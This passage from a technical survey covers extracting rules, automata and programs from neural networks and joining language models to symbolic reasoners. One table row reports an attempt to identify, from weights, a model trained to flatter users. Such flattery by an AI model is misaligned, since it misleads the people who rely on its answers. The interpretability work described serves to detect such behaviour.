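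To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the 10 images that activate it most strongly and compares the active regions with object outlines that people have drawn and labelled. If the regions overlap most with cabinets and almost as much with doors, the filter's name includes both. The finished rules replace all the later layers, and the system can run them as a program.

This doesn't work directly for vision transformers, which have no filters tied to local patterns. They divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) therefore replaces the final layer with 128 new units and retrains the model. The system, NeSyViT, adds three terms to the loss. One makes the units respond similarly to images of the same class, another pushes each unit towards 0 or 1,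 and the third keeps most units off. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the units.

The table shows each system's accuracy next to an ordinary network's. The fidelity figures compare the NeSyFOLD rules with the convolutional network (CNN) they came from.

| Task | CNN | NeSyFOLD | Fidelity | Conditions | Vision transformer | NeSyViT | Rules (conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 99% | 100% | 2 (2) |
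| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 98% | 99% | 3 (3) |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 90% | 98% | 5 (5) |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 76% | 94% | 10 (14) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 99% | 98% | 43 (51) |

NeSyFOLD's rules describe the network fairly well when there are two or three classes. When there are ten kinds of room to classify, the rules disagree with the network on more than half of the images, so an inspector who read all 131 conditions would learn little about the network. Padalkar and colleagues also retrained the CNNs so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. Averaged over seven tasks, this cut the number of conditions from 120 to 36 and raised the rules' accuracy from 75% to 78%, but the shorter rules describe the retrained networks rather than the original ones.

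NeSyViT's rules are more accurate than the standard transformer on six of seven tasks, with an average gain of about five points across all seven. The new losses probably explain most of the gain, since they changed how the whole model learned. The rules describe only the retrained model, and Padalkar and Gupta do not report how closely the rules match the standard transformer's behavior.

The rules are short partly because training encourages each unit to respond to a single class. The 43 traffic signs need 43 rules over about 44 units. Like Prophecy's rule for the digit 5, such rules nearly restate the answer, and the transformer still does the difficult part of the recognition.

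For three kinds of room, the labelled rules are:

1. It is a bedroom if the "bed" unit is on.
2. Otherwise, it is a bathroom if the "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" unit is off.
3. Otherwise, it is a kitchen if the "refrigerator" unit is on.

These three rules classify 99% of the test images correctly. But the second would classify any picture that activates none of the units as a bathroom. The names are also unreliable. Padalkar and Gupta found that the first unit consistently responds to beds, while the other two respond to a mixture of features.

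### Rules that a solver can check

Designers can build a model around named concepts from the start, instead of naming its units after training. A concept model learns from labelled examples to predict concepts such as "black wings", then uses them to predict an answer such as "pigeon". In most such models, an ordinary network predicts every concept separately. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a model called H-CMR that also learns rules for predicting some concepts from others. It stores several rules for each of these concepts, and a neural component selects among them for each image.

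People can check the stored rules against a constraint, such as Debot and colleagues' example that whenever the model predicts "black wings", it must not predict "white wings" or "pigeon". Since the model could select any stored rule, the constraint has to hold for all of them. Suppose the rules for "white wings" are "if not black wings" and "if pale belly and not black wings". Neither can apply when the model predicts "black wings", so the model will never predict "white wings" as well.

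If the second rule were just "if pale belly", a solver would find a counterexample in which the model selects that rule for a bird with black wings and a pale belly. The model might never do this in practice, so a failed check is only a warning. A successful check covers every image, but only in terms of the predicted concepts, and the first of these still come from an ordinary network.

Debot and colleagues found that H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as comparable models on four datasets. A person can correct a concept while the model is running, and the correction carries over to the concepts that depend on it.

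Most image classifiers have no built-in concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network to define the terms of a rule. One example rule is that a self-driving car must stop in front of a stop sign. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that picks out all stop signs, but people can train a detector. The rule then becomes "if the detector detects a stop sign, the driving network must output 'stop'". A solver can treat the two networks as one larger network and search for an image that breaks the rule.

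As with the swapped pedestrians and red lights, the proof is only as reliable as the detector, which may miss a faded sign. If the detector mistakes random noise for a sign, the solver can return that noise as a counterexample, although no car would ever encounter it.

### Whether single units have clear meanings

NeSyFOLD names each filter, which works best if each filter stands for one thing. Many researchers have doubted that filters normally do, because a network can store more features than it has units (superposition).

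Suppose two units, whose values may be negative, have to represent three features. The network could represent A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by the feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, the units' values are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are only about 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first unit helps represent all three features, so no single name fits it.

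Sawant and Krejčí consider superposition a major obstacle to interpreting networks. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Rules would then refer to the autoencoder's features, and someone would have to show that those features match what the original network uses.

Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the case for superposition, now rejects it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that most units have clear meanings and that researchers misread the early evidence. Part of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. Researchers assumed that later units put the information back together. Cammarata says that no later unit reads that combination,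 so the information was present but not used.

The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of them are after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions have broader units, such as one for all cars where a larger version has units for particular kinds of car, but their units don't mix unrelated things either.

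The essay's preliminary estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the unit responses examined had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of units in an older model counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and says most of the remaining mixtures arose as units grew into related areas. One unit, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

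The 2019 intervention experiment does not settle the dispute. Changing one unit had little effect on the output, as expected under superposition, but the same would happen if many units with clear meanings each contributed a little. The retrained InceptionV1 is stronger evidence because it shows that a change of architecture can remove most of the confusion without adding units, though this may not hold for every network.

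Units with clear meanings would be easier to name, but a rule also needs a threshold for when a unit counts as on. Cammarata describes a unit for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. The rule "if this unit is on, the text is about the Titanic" might be accurate only with a high threshold. Cammarata accepts that the share of units with a single meaning depends on how many weak responses one counts.

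Whether a unit is a mixture also depends on what counts as a single concept. Padalkar and Gupta treat the unit labelled "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" as a mixture. By Cammarata's account of small networks, it could instead represent one broad concept, kitchen equipment, and only its label would be poor.

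## Sequence models translated into automata and programs

The rules in the last two cases describe what a network computes from one image or one row of numbers. A network that processes a sequence, such as text, also has to keep track of what came before. Its translation must therefore describe how its internal state changes from one symbol to the next, which both automata and programs can do.

### Grouping the states of a recurrent network

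A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step it combines the symbol with its current internal state, a list of numbers, to compute the next state. A final layer uses the last state to accept or reject the sequence.

A deterministic finite automaton does the same job with a limited number of states. It has a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" can recognise sequences with an even number of 1s. It starts in "even", which is also its accepting state, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. On the sequence 1, 0, 1 it moves to "odd", stays there, returns to "even" and accepts.

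Each entry in the table is a rule, such as "if the state is even and the next symbol is 1, the new state is odd". Every combination of state and symbol has exactly one entry, so the rules cannot contradict each other and always determine the new state, but they may still describe the network incorrectly.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles extracted automata by dividing each hidden unit's range of values into equal intervals, which cuts the space of internal states into cells. Each cell becomes one state of the automaton. The method starts from the network's initial state, tries every symbol, records which cell the network moves to, and repeats this from each new cell. It tries only one internal state per cell, so if two internal states in the same cell behave differently, the automaton will be wrong about one of them.

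Smaller cells make such errors rarer, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. If each unit has two intervals, the eight-unit networks that Omlin and Giles used have 256 cells, and a 50-unit network has about 10^15. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried the method on networks with 50 or more units, and it did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states. They were often right on over 99% of the sequences they covered, but they covered almost no sequences of 1,000 symbols. Even the 99% may be weak evidence that the method works, because there were so many cells that nearly every internal state could have been in a different one.

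### Refining an automaton through disagreement

Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* can learn an automaton exactly if it has a way to find out whether any given sequence is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is right. Running the network settles the first matter. The second is much harder, since nobody can run the network on every possible sequence. Their method approximates it by comparing two descriptions of the network:

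1. L* runs the network on a number of sequences and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. A grouping of the network's internal states gives a second automaton, as in Omlin and Giles's method. At first, all internal states are in one group.
3. A search goes through both automata in parallel, looking for a sequence on which they disagree.
4. The network classifies that sequence. If the L* automaton was wrong, L* uses the sequence to propose a better one. If the grouping was wrong, the method splits a group.
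5. The search starts again, and ends when the automata agree or time runs out.

The method splits a group only when a real sequence shows that the group is too broad, so the automata stay small. On the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s often used as a test, it found the correct automaton for each language in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and the method recovered the exact automaton used to produce the training data in 36 cases.

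Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues expect an exact test to be intractable, much as rule checking is for ReLU networks in the worst case.

The counterexamples can be more useful than the automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses such as "0@m.com", and it classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method generated seven counterexamples, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. The network misclassified three of the seven, and the proposed automaton misclassified the other four.

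This extraction failed as a translation. The last automaton had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training sequences was close to chance. But the three errors are real, because each comes from running the network itself. An inaccurate automaton can therefore still guide a search for faults, if someone knows what the network is supposed to accept.

A second network was trained to recognise balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, but each counterexample made the proposed automaton correct to one more level. It became correct to a depth of eight, compared with two for random sampling. The search then found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepts, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

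### From a transformer to a program

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in the sequence, rather than passing a single state from symbol to symbol. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. Each head gives these positions weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the information there. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

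In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a programming language called RASP, whose operations work on whole sequences in a similar way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a version of it called D-RASP, which has four main operations:

- "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one. For example, it can give a high score wherever the same token appears.
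- "Aggregate" uses those scores to take a weighted average over the sequence so far.
- "Element-wise operation" applies a function to the values at a single position.
- "Project" turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

The first two together act as an attention head, the third as a feedforward network, and the fourth as the output layer.

Whether the translation is exact depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer repeatedly divides each of its internal lists by that list's standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole list, so the contributions of different heads affect one another and can't be traced separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant divisor would give almost the same results, which makes the step linear. They prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the program has the same outputs as the transformer.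 The program's variables also suffice to recompute the transformer's internal lists at every layer, whereas the L* automaton has no such link to internal states.

The program follows every route that information can take, so its size is a problem. It starts with two variables, one for tokens and one for positions. In a layer with four heads, each head produces a new version of every variable, so two variables become ten, counting the originals. Handling each variable separately in the feedforward network doubles this to 20, and every further layer multiplies the number by ten again. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

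Most of these lines contribute nothing important. Huang and colleagues put adjustable gates on parts of the program, then train as many gates as possible to close while keeping the predictions similar to the original ones. Closing a gate intervenes on the network, so this causal pruning shows whether the network needs that part. They begin with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out all the millions of lines. Where possible, they replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "same token". They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. An input with several predictions counts as a match only if the program and the transformer agree on all of them.

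Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines. They calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and choose the character with the highest score.

### Counting brackets in four lines

Another network learned which symbols can come next in a string of brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" as the opening bracket and "b" as the closing one. The program recovered from it has four lines:

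1. Average all the tokens read so far. This gives the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers (each string has one).
2. Apply a function to these three shares.
3. Use the results as scores for the possible next symbols.
4. Allow every symbol with a positive score.

The function in line 2 allows an opening bracket if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of start markers. It allows a closing bracket if "a" has a larger share than "b", and allows the string to end if the two shares are equal.

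| Read so far | Share of start markers | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| start a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | a, b |
| start a b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a, end |
| start a a a a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | b |

The program uses the start marker to measure depth. Averaging gives each symbol's share of the string rather than its count, so four unclosed brackets produce a smaller difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets in a long string than in a short one. The start marker appears only once, so its share shrinks at the same rate and can serve as the unit of depth.

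The program also reflects a gap in the network's training data, which contained only valid strings. For those strings, counting is enough, and the program ignores the order of the brackets. It treats "ba" like "ab" and would let either string end there, although "ba" closes a bracket before opening one. The 90% match also applies only to valid strings.

Line 2 is harder to read than the other three because it contains a fitted function. The thresholds above are a human interpretation of how that function behaves, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with 11 sample inputs. Networks for brackets nested up to two and up to 12 deep gave more complicated versions of the same program, in which "a" and "b" have unequal weights.

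### Networks that decompile and networks that do not

Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues tested whether such networks contain short programs. They trained networks with up to four layers on inputs of at most 50 tokens, and for each task kept the one that generalised best. In the table, a network counts as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens.

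| Type of task | Best network generalises? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The successful algorithms include sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a list in which no item repeats. The copying program first records the token before each position. To choose the next token, it finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models, and called them induction heads, but here decompilation produced the program automatically.

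The failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even). An automaton needs only two states for parity, yet the best transformer was right on 63% of the longest inputs. Weiss and colleagues extracted all seven Tomita grammars from recurrent networks, whereas Huang and colleagues decompiled only three from transformers, and three of the other four transformers had not generalised. The success of an extraction method thus depends partly on whether its symbolic language suits the network's architecture.

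The assumption about layer normalisation did not hold in the five formal-language networks that generalised but could not be decompiled. One of these networks had learned brackets nested up to three deep. Decompilation worked for the versions with depths of two and four, so the task is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The link between generalising and decompiling is also weaker than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each algorithm from different random starting points. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven were successfully decompiled. On a task that interleaves three votes between 0s and 1s, two were decompiled although none generalised. The programs were fairly consistent across networks. On the task of finding the most frequent character, the ten networks had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program.

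Poor performance on long inputs explains only some failures of decompilation. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on long inputs, and tried to match them only up to 50 tokens. Three then passed the layer-normalisation test and three still did not, so a network can be accurate on its training lengths without containing a short program of this kind.

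A program can also reach a 90% match while omitting the network's mistakes. One of the sorting networks is right on 94.8% of the longest lists, so a program that sorts perfectly would match it on about that share of them and pass the test. KBANN's extracted rules had the same weakness.

### Transformers built for extraction

Another approach is to design the transformer so that a program is easy to extract from it. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer. Its internal lists consist of separate variables, and each layer adds new variables instead of changing the old ones, so no two quantities share the same numbers. An attention head can only fetch a value from one position. Small feedforward networks do all the arithmetic, and each usually reads just two variables.

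Training cannot work directly with all-or-nothing choices such as "fetch from position 3", just as it cannot work directly with true and false in SATNet. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the network mix several options at first and gradually force it to settle on one, a process called temperature annealing.

Extraction then tests whether each head always looks back a fixed number of steps or always picks the largest or smallest value within a certain distance. For each feedforward network, a search program called PySR looks for a short formula that fits its inputs and outputs. Working backwards from the output, the method joins these pieces into a Python program. One task was to decide whether the last two bits contain an odd number of 1s. A head can fetch the previous bit, and a formula such as a + b − 2ab then gives 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when equal.

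Zhang and colleagues report that the Discrete Transformer performs similarly to MIPS on the tasks both can handle. MIPS, a 2024 method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, first has to convert internal states into whole numbers, while the Discrete Transformer also works for tasks whose intermediate values vary continuously.

The resulting program describes only the network built for extraction, as with the vision transformers that Padalkar and Gupta retrained. The approach therefore suits someone who has only examples of a task and wants a program for it, but it does not help with inspecting an existing model.

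### Python programs in place of attention heads

Huang and colleagues translated whole networks, but very small ones. They think a simple program is unlikely to describe an entire language model, because the training data contains so much varied knowledge, but the model might contain short programs for particular tasks. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, translated one kind of component, the attention head, in language models with up to about three billion weights.

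Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four other language models, for about $150 in total. Each program is meant to predict a head's attention weights from the text alone. For each head, Claude was given a summary of the strongest weights recorded while the model processed simple children's stories. It wrote candidate programs, then revised the best one after seeing where it did well and badly.

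Hayes and colleagues score a program by comparing the weights it gives to words with the weights the head gives them. They take the smaller of the two weights for each word, add these up, and divide by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, while the program gives the first word 1 and the second 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 0.67. Using the best available program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. It was lower for BERT, whose heads can give weight to later words as well as earlier ones.

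The rise from GPT-2 to Llama is encouraging for extracting programs from larger models, but it may partly reflect heads that do very little. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, whatever the text, which a very simple program can imitate. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program Claude had written for a different head fitted better than the one written for that head. A close fit may therefore show only that two heads attend to similar positions.

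Replacing heads with their programs is a stronger test. Hayes and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a language model is about the next token; at a perplexity of 10, it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads, starting with those whose programs fit best, raised perplexity by as little as 16%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, models generally kept their performance with 30% to 40% of heads replaced.

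Much of this tolerance could mean only that the replaced heads are unnecessary, so Hayes and colleagues also tried deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did at every stage. In TinyLlama, the two were equally harmful until about a quarter of the heads were gone, so the 25% figure is no evidence that its programs work. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5% to 10% of heads. A bad program can therefore do far more damage than deleting the head, which makes the success of the matching programs in GPT-2 and Llama more convincing.

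The programs determine only which tokens an attention head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and how later layers use it. The programs show that researchers can describe a good deal of attention in billion-weight models symbolically, but even together they do not form a program that performs a task.

### An untrained network that gives the same automaton

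In most networks, nobody knows in advance which internal states a correct automaton should have. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, built a test in which those states are known. The training data came from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. Such a model moves randomly between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. Small transformers trained to predict the next symbol all came close to the best possible predictions.

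X then divided each network's internal states into four groups by similarity, matched the groups to the four hidden states, and counted the transitions between groups. These counts give a probabilistic automaton to compare with the true one. The matching step used the true states, which would not be available for an ordinary network. In the table, 0 means the extracted transition probabilities are exactly right, and higher numbers mean larger errors. The three rows differ in how clearly the visible symbols reveal the hidden state.

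| Symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, the trained network's automaton is far better than one from shuffled groups, but a network with random weights gives almost the same automaton. The random network's internal states still depend on the symbols it reads, and in this version the symbols carry a lot of information about the hidden state. The automaton is roughly correct about the process that generated the data, but extracting it does not show that the network learned anything. Training clearly helped only in the middle row.

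X got better evidence by replacing the network's internal state on one sequence with its state from another. It measured how much more the prediction changed when the two states came from different groups than when they came from the same group. The difference was 0.227 in the clearest version, 0.072 in the middle one and 0.002 in the hardest. So the groups affect the trained network's predictions in the clearest version, although the extracted transitions could not establish that.

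In the hardest version, the network's predictions are still close to optimal, but four states barely describe it. An ideal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities vary continuously. When the symbols leave a lot of doubt about the hidden state, reducing the probabilities to four groups probably loses most of this information.

### A language model that reads weights

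All the methods described so far use a fixed procedure to turn numbers into symbols. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues used a language model instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They found that Astra could determine from raw weights what small networks had learned to do, repair networks without training them, and write working networks from scratch. They released complete logs of every experiment.

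Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, used those logs to separate results measured over many trials from those that rest on a few correct answers.

| Astra's task | Result | Maier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a small language model's mathematics | from 7.9% to 48.1% on a standard test | measured, but one run for each amount of testing allowed |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | from 0 of 256 attempts to 1,024 of 1,024 | measured, but one task and one edit |
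| Write a network that plays Breakout | 517.4 points, against 25.3 for a trained network | measured, but shows writing, not reading |
| Name the game or shape that a network learned | 4 of 4 games, 3 of 3 shapes | few cases, with helpful clues |
| Name the language that a small text model learned | 6 of 6 attempts | stated confidence of only 48% to 62% |
| Find the copying heads in those text models | exactly right in all three | checked against measurements |
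| Pick out a model trained to flatter users | 0 of 4 from weights alone, 3 of 3 with attention patterns | guessing would get all three right one time in eight |

To write the Breakout network, Astra worked out where the ball would land and had the paddle move there, then turned that plan into weights. KBANN also compiles explicit knowledge into a network. Turning a known plan into weights is a real ability, but as Maier points out, it does not show that a model can understand weights that came from training.

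In the game-naming test, which does involve trained weights, Astra read the 17,253 weights of one network without any tools and named Breakout with 99% confidence. The prompt labelled the network's inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects" at each position on the grid. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that three lines of Python can turn the first layer into a map of each role's weights across the grid. For Breakout, the "agent" weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. A person could recognise at least three of the four games from such maps.

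Weaker models can have this ability too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, which identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, though it took 46 to 65 minutes for each. Willison also argues for separating what a model can read directly from what it can do by running code, since the original experiments include both.

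Like earlier methods, Astra needs something that links numbers to meanings, and its success at reading weights seems to depend on how close the weights are to inputs or outputs with known meanings. It still named the right language when the text models' input and output layers were removed, but with much less confidence. It found the copying heads using a method that human researchers had already published. It failed to identify flattery, which has no obvious place in the weights, until it could observe the model running.

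The repair of the language model is the best evidence that such a reading can be useful. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it reaches its answer length limit, a fault its developers had documented. Astra could run code and test the model a limited number of times. It traced the repetition to a direction in the internal state, to which two layers contribute, and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. The share of answers that hit the limit on the mathematics test fell from 93% to 33%, which supports the diagnosis in the same way as closing a gate supports a line of a D-RASP program. Scores on arithmetic and instruction-following tests also rose, because the same fault had been spoiling those answers. The edit could not add mathematical ability, and a similar attempt on a model that rarely repeats itself had almost no effect.

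Maier noted that Takehi and colleagues had not compared the edit with simpler ways to stop repetition. Barry's *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) made that comparison four days later. Astra had taken about eight hours to choose which weights to change and by how much. Barry treated that choice as a linear program and solved it in a few minutes, changing one-eighth as many weights. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the internal state while the model runs also stopped the repetition. But Barry worked from Astra's edit and already knew what to look for, and neither method alone would have found the cause of the repetition.

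## Language models joined to symbolic reasoners

An exact program can do arithmetic or logic in place of a language model's hidden units, provided that something first translates the problem into symbols. In one design, a separate component reads the problem from the model's hidden state, and a fixed rule computes the answer. In the other, the model writes the problem out in logic, and a solver works from that text without access to the hidden state.

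### Arithmetic inside a hidden state

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, added exact arithmetic to LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers. Given a question such as "What is 842 mod 910?", their system works in five steps:

1. The model processes the question as far as layer 17, where its hidden state for the latest token is a list of 4,096 numbers.
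2. An encoder turns this list into a symbolic vector that holds the two numbers and the type of problem.
3. A program reads the digits and the problem type from the vector and runs an ordinary Python function for that type.
4. The program writes the result as a new symbolic vector, and a decoder turns it back into a hidden state.
5. The system averages this state with the original one, and the model's remaining layers produce the answer.

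A symbolic vector is a list of numbers that stores several facts at once. Each digit has its own list, and so does each place (ones, tens and hundreds). To store "4 in the tens place", the method binds two lists by circular convolution, which multiplies each number in one by each number in the other and adds up the products in a fixed pattern. Suppose each list has only four numbers, "tens" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the digit 4 is (0, 0, 1, 0). Binding them gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The inverse of "tens" is also (0, 0, 0, 1), and binding the result with it gives back (0, 0, 1, 0), the digit 4.

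The number 842 is the sum of three such pairs. Reading one digit from the sum also picks up noise from the other two, so the program chooses the digit whose list is most similar to the result. Real symbolic vectors are much longer than four numbers, which keeps the noise small.

The encoder and decoder are both linear maps. The encoder learns from problems whose digits and type are known. The decoder needs extra training inside the model because the later layers were trained on states that describe the question rather than the answer.

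Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained the system on eight types of problem with numbers of up to three digits, and kept two more types for testing. They compared it with the plain model, the model prompted to reason step by step, and the model fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | Plain model | Step by step | LoRA | With symbolic rule |
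|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of x divided by y | 57.0 | 74.0 | 18.3 | 98.0 |
| Product, last three digits | 0.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.8 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| Least common multiple, last three digits | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 88.2 |
| Remainder of x² divided by y | 3.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | 65.3 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.0 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 92.3 |
| Bitwise XOR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 97.3 |
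| Bitwise OR | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 86.9 |
| Addition (not trained) | 100.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 | 99.7 |
| Integer division (not trained) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 98.1 |

Across the eight trained problem types, the average score is 90% with the symbolic rule, 28% with step-by-step reasoning and 18% with each of the other two methods. The paper's headline figure, 24.5 times as many problems solved, is less informative because it averages ratios, and most of it comes from a few tasks on which the baselines score 1% to 3%.

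The Python functions never make arithmetic mistakes, and none of the baselines had a calculator. The prompt also states both numbers and the operation, so a program could read them from the text without an encoder. The interesting result is that one linear map can recover them from a hidden state halfway through the model. This shows that the state contains the numbers and the operation, but not how the model would have used them, because the rule replaces the model's own calculation.

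At layer 17, the encoder misreads 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens digits and 1.0% of ones digits. If these errors were independent, about 9% of problems would contain a misread digit. The system fails on 35% of the x² problems. Unless misreadings are far more common in those problems, most of the failures happen after the rule has computed the right answer, when the decoder returns it to the model. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest adding decoders at several layers.

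The system is supposed to leave the hidden state alone for problem types it wasn't trained on. It compares the type it has read with each of the eight trained types and acts only if the highest similarity is at least 0.8. A question about remainders scored 1.03 for the right type and close to 0 for the rest. A question about integer division scored at most 0.57, for remainders, so the model answered it unaided. The small drops on addition and integer division suggest that the system sometimes acts when it shouldn't. Still, it did far less harm than LoRA, which reduced addition from 100% to 1%. The claim that the method does not hinder the model on other tasks rests on addition and integer division, both arithmetic on two numbers.

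### Writing the problem as logic

The 2023 system Logic-LM is an early example of the other design. A language model translates a problem from English into logic, and a solver draws the conclusion. If the solver can't run the translation, its error message goes back to the model, which tries again. This process doesn't catch well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, because they produce no error message.

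Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, compared designs that put logic inside the network ("integrative") with those that attach a solver ("hybrid"), building one system of each kind. In the integrative system, every unit of the network becomes one of the 16 possible logic gates on two true-or-false inputs, such as "a and b". In the hybrid system, one small language model writes down relevant facts and another translates them into the logic language Clingo, whose solver then answers the question.

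The network of gates classified 78.6% of cases correctly on a small breast cancer data set, compared with 75.3% for an ordinary network. The two performed about equally well on census data. Chen tested the hybrid system on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock.

| System | Correct | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reasoning step by step | 60.6% | 0.6% |
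| Hybrid system | 54.5% | 1.5% |
| Hybrid system without syntax control | 48.5% | 17.8% |

Syntax control stops the translating model from producing any symbol that Clingo's grammar forbids. It removed nearly all the unreadable translations, but the hybrid system still did worse than the language model alone, and only a little better than guessing. Chen attributes this to mistranslation. For example, one fact may give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver cannot compare. Mistranslation is probably only part of the explanation, because a language model can reach the right answer even when the facts it wrote down are incomplete, whereas a solver can use only those facts.

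Chen nevertheless considers the hybrid design more promising, because nobody can follow an argument through the 640 gates of the breast cancer network, and because replacing a language model with gates loses everything else the model can do. This preference isn't based on the two systems' scores, since they share no benchmark. The loss of other abilities is a problem for networks made entirely of gates, but not for every integrative design, since Dhanraj and Eliasmith's rule works inside a language model that keeps its other abilities. Chen's hybrid results also come from models with about seven billion weights that were already old in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models translate.

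### Rewarding steps that a solver can verify
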